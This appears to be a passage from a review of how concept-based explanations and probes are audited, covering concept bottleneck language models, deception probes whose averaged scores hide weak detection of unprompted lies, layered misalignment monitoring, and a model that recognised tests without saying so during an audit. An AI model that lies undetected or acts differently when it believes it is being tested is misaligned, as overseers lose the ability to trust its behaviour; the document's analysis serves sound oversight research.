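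Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The table gives their median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues: normal model | Not told: reliant model | Told about possible cues: normal model | Told: reliant model |
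|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people slightly more cautious about models that relied on cues, but a median rating of 3 does not amount to rejecting them. Only people who knew about possible cues and saw TCAV's results tended to reject these models.

These were ordinary networks, but a CBM's explanation has the same limitation, because it can't include a tag that isn't on the concept list. An auditor can still learn something without guessing the cue, by changing the concept and checking whether the score changes. In the knee audit, half of the reports remained after the spurs were removed, a sign that something else was influencing them, though no one had yet identified it.

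Testing whether the score stays the same when only cues change is harder, because the list of possible cues is endless. The auditor can change many at once by testing the model at a hospital that supplied no training data, or by placing the same piece of bone in x-rays of other knees. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is evidence against the model relying on any cue that differed, including unknown ones. But a cue that is part of the disease, such as hardened bone, would also accompany spurs at the new hospital, so testing there wouldn't show whether the model relies on it.

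### Concept bottlenecks in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents two kinds of language model with a concept bottleneck, one that classifies text and one that generates it.

For the classifier, ChatGPT proposed concepts for each class, between 208 and 476 per dataset. A separate model then scored how similar each text was to each concept, and these scores became the concept labels. Sun and colleagues corrected the labels by setting a score to zero whenever its concept belonged to a different class from the text. This raised label accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, to roughly the level of an ordinary model.

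The correction also makes the concept labels depend on the class. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative restaurant reviews, the correction sets its label to zero for every positive review, even one that praises the food but complains about the price. A predictor could learn to match these labels partly by recognising whether the review is positive, just as bird models can match CUB's labels by recognising the species.

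Sun and colleagues judged the classifier's concepts by human ratings instead of concept accuracy. Workers saw the texts that activated each concept most strongly and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the texts fitted the concept's name. The average was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for an earlier design. These ratings cover only the texts with the highest scores. If the top texts for "overpriced" are all angry reviews that mention the price, their ratings can't show whether the score depends on the price or the anger.

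An experiment on the label predictor was more direct. When the researchers switched off the concept "overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 restaurant reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model found that 2,162 of these reviews, or 79%, did describe something as overpriced. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other negative reviews also described something as overpriced.

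The text-writing model's concepts were the datasets' own classes, such as sports news or business news. Concept accuracy was the share of texts for which the right class's neuron was the most active, so it amounted to ordinary classification accuracy. The bottleneck also had extra unnamed neurons, because a few topics can't determine every next word. One version was trained to keep information about the named concepts out of these neurons. The researchers then set one concept neuron to a high value and used another classifier to check whether the generated text was on that topic.

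| Dataset | Concept accuracy: with this training | Concept accuracy: without | Steering success: with this training | Steering success: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 96.4% | 96.8% | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.6% | 98.3% | 95% | 69% |
| News topics | 94.4% | 94.2% | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% | 99.3% | 76% | 21% |

The two versions had almost the same concept accuracy, but the concept neurons controlled the text much better in one than in the other. Concept accuracy did not reflect this difference because it measures how well the text predicts the neuron, while steering measures how much the neuron affects the text.

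Sun and colleagues also trained a chatbot with a neuron that detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy. The training data combined two collections of prompts. If most of the harmful requests came from one and most of the harmless ones from the other, the neuron could have told them apart by style alone. An auditor could check what the neuron detects by measuring its accuracy within each collection and by testing it on harmless requests about violence, such as a question about a murder in a novel.

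A larger design appears in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It splits the model's internal state, just before the model predicts the next word, into three parts that add up:

*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Because the parts are added together, anyone can calculate how much each named concept contributed to a predicted word, and how much came from the parts without names. This strongly supports the claim that the output depends on the concepts as stated. It doesn't show which features of the text activated a concept. The contribution of a "medical advice" concept could be calculated just as exactly if the concept actually responded to formal wording.

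### Probes for deception

Most language models have no bottleneck, so researchers train probes to read concepts from their activations. Deception is a much-studied concept, but it is hard to label because a transcript doesn't show intentions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes one probe built from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", by subtracting the model's activations for the answer "No" from those for "Yes". The probe separates those two answers, but researchers have to test whether it also separates lies from honest statements.

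*Position* (2026) tested published deception probes on text that has the usual cues of deception but isn't deceptive. In some cases the user had asked for sarcasm or for wrong answers only. In others, the model played a medieval peasant with false beliefs, or translated a deceptive line that someone else had written. The probes often raised false alarms. This suggests that they respond partly to false or theatrical wording, though it doesn't show that they detect nothing else.

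The opposite failure, missing real cases, may not show in an average. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models. Most of the deceptive answers in the test came from models instructed to deceive. Only 271 of 2,979 were unprompted for the smaller model, and 122 of 2,928 for the larger.

An AUC over a mixed group of lies is the average of the AUCs for each kind, weighted by how common it is. Suppose a detector ranked every prompted lie above every truthful answer but did no better than chance on unprompted lies. With the larger model's proportions, its AUC would be

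0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.98

The reported figure combines prompted and unprompted deception. When the researchers scored the two separately, using a paired version of AUC, prompted deception scored 0.90 to 1.00 and unprompted deception 0.53 to 0.72. The detectors may have mainly picked up the instruction to deceive, or some of the unprompted falsehoods may have been honest mistakes, with no deception to find. Either way, the combined figure is weak evidence of how well the detectors catch unprompted lies, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

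The names of more specific probes can also overstate what they measure. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes aimed at different kinds of deception. Scores from several of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. If these four scores rose together, an overseer would have something close to one piece of evidence, not four. Control probes formed a separate group, however, so the deception probes had picked up something that the controls had not.

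A probe that detects deception well may not identify what produces it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used probes both to detect deception and to steer models, and found cases where they succeeded at one but not the other. As with the writing models above, an overseer needs separate evidence for detection and for steering.

### Scores as part of a monitoring system

A score can be useful for monitoring even when it isn't accurate enough for a verdict. Suppose 100 of a million actions by AI agents are harmful, and a probe flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 10,089 actions, of which only 90, or 0.9%, are harmful. Those flags are far too unreliable to serve as verdicts, but reviewing only the flagged actions reduces the number needing a closer look by 99% and still includes most of the harmful ones.

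OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

A filter's misses matter more than its false alarms, because later layers can dismiss a false alarm but may never receive a missed case. If the probe above detected one kind of harm no better than chance, it would flag only 1% of those cases, the same rate at which it flags harmless actions. Its overall detection rate could still be high if that kind of harm were rare in the test, as unprompted deception was in the lie detector study.

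Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned towards monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may catch less. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

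One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original activation but does not explicitly reward true descriptions. Accurate recovery therefore raises the same doubt as high concept accuracy, since a description could help the second model for reasons other than the meaning a person reads in it.

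During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated the descriptions as hypotheses and checked them with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used a heat map in the same way, then tested what it suggested by cutting out the source tag.

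### The case for named concepts

Researchers could find many of the failures described here only because each score was named for a concept, though the failures could make concept models look worse than models that report only a final score. A score named "deception" should stay low for a translator's honest work, and one named "bone spurs" should fall when the spurs are gone. It is harder to say what would count as a mistake in a final score of 0.83 for "risk", because the name implies much less about how the score should behave.

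Concept names also help while a model is in use. If a monitor flags an agent's action as "hiding an error", a reviewer can look for the error, whereas a reviewer who sees only "anomalous" first has to work out what to look for. In the user studies described earlier, people missed many of the wrong concepts but noticed some, which they could not have done if the model had given an answer without an explanation.

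The advantage is a matter of degree, since auditors can also test an ordinary classifier's final answer, and Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score requires only that. A knee model with ten concepts adds ten claims that a radiologist can check, each closer to what is visible in the x-ray than the grade is. But a concept's name can also lead people to trust an untested score more than they should. A vendor could reduce that risk by publishing, next to each concept's accuracy, how often the score changed when someone changed the concept and nothing else.
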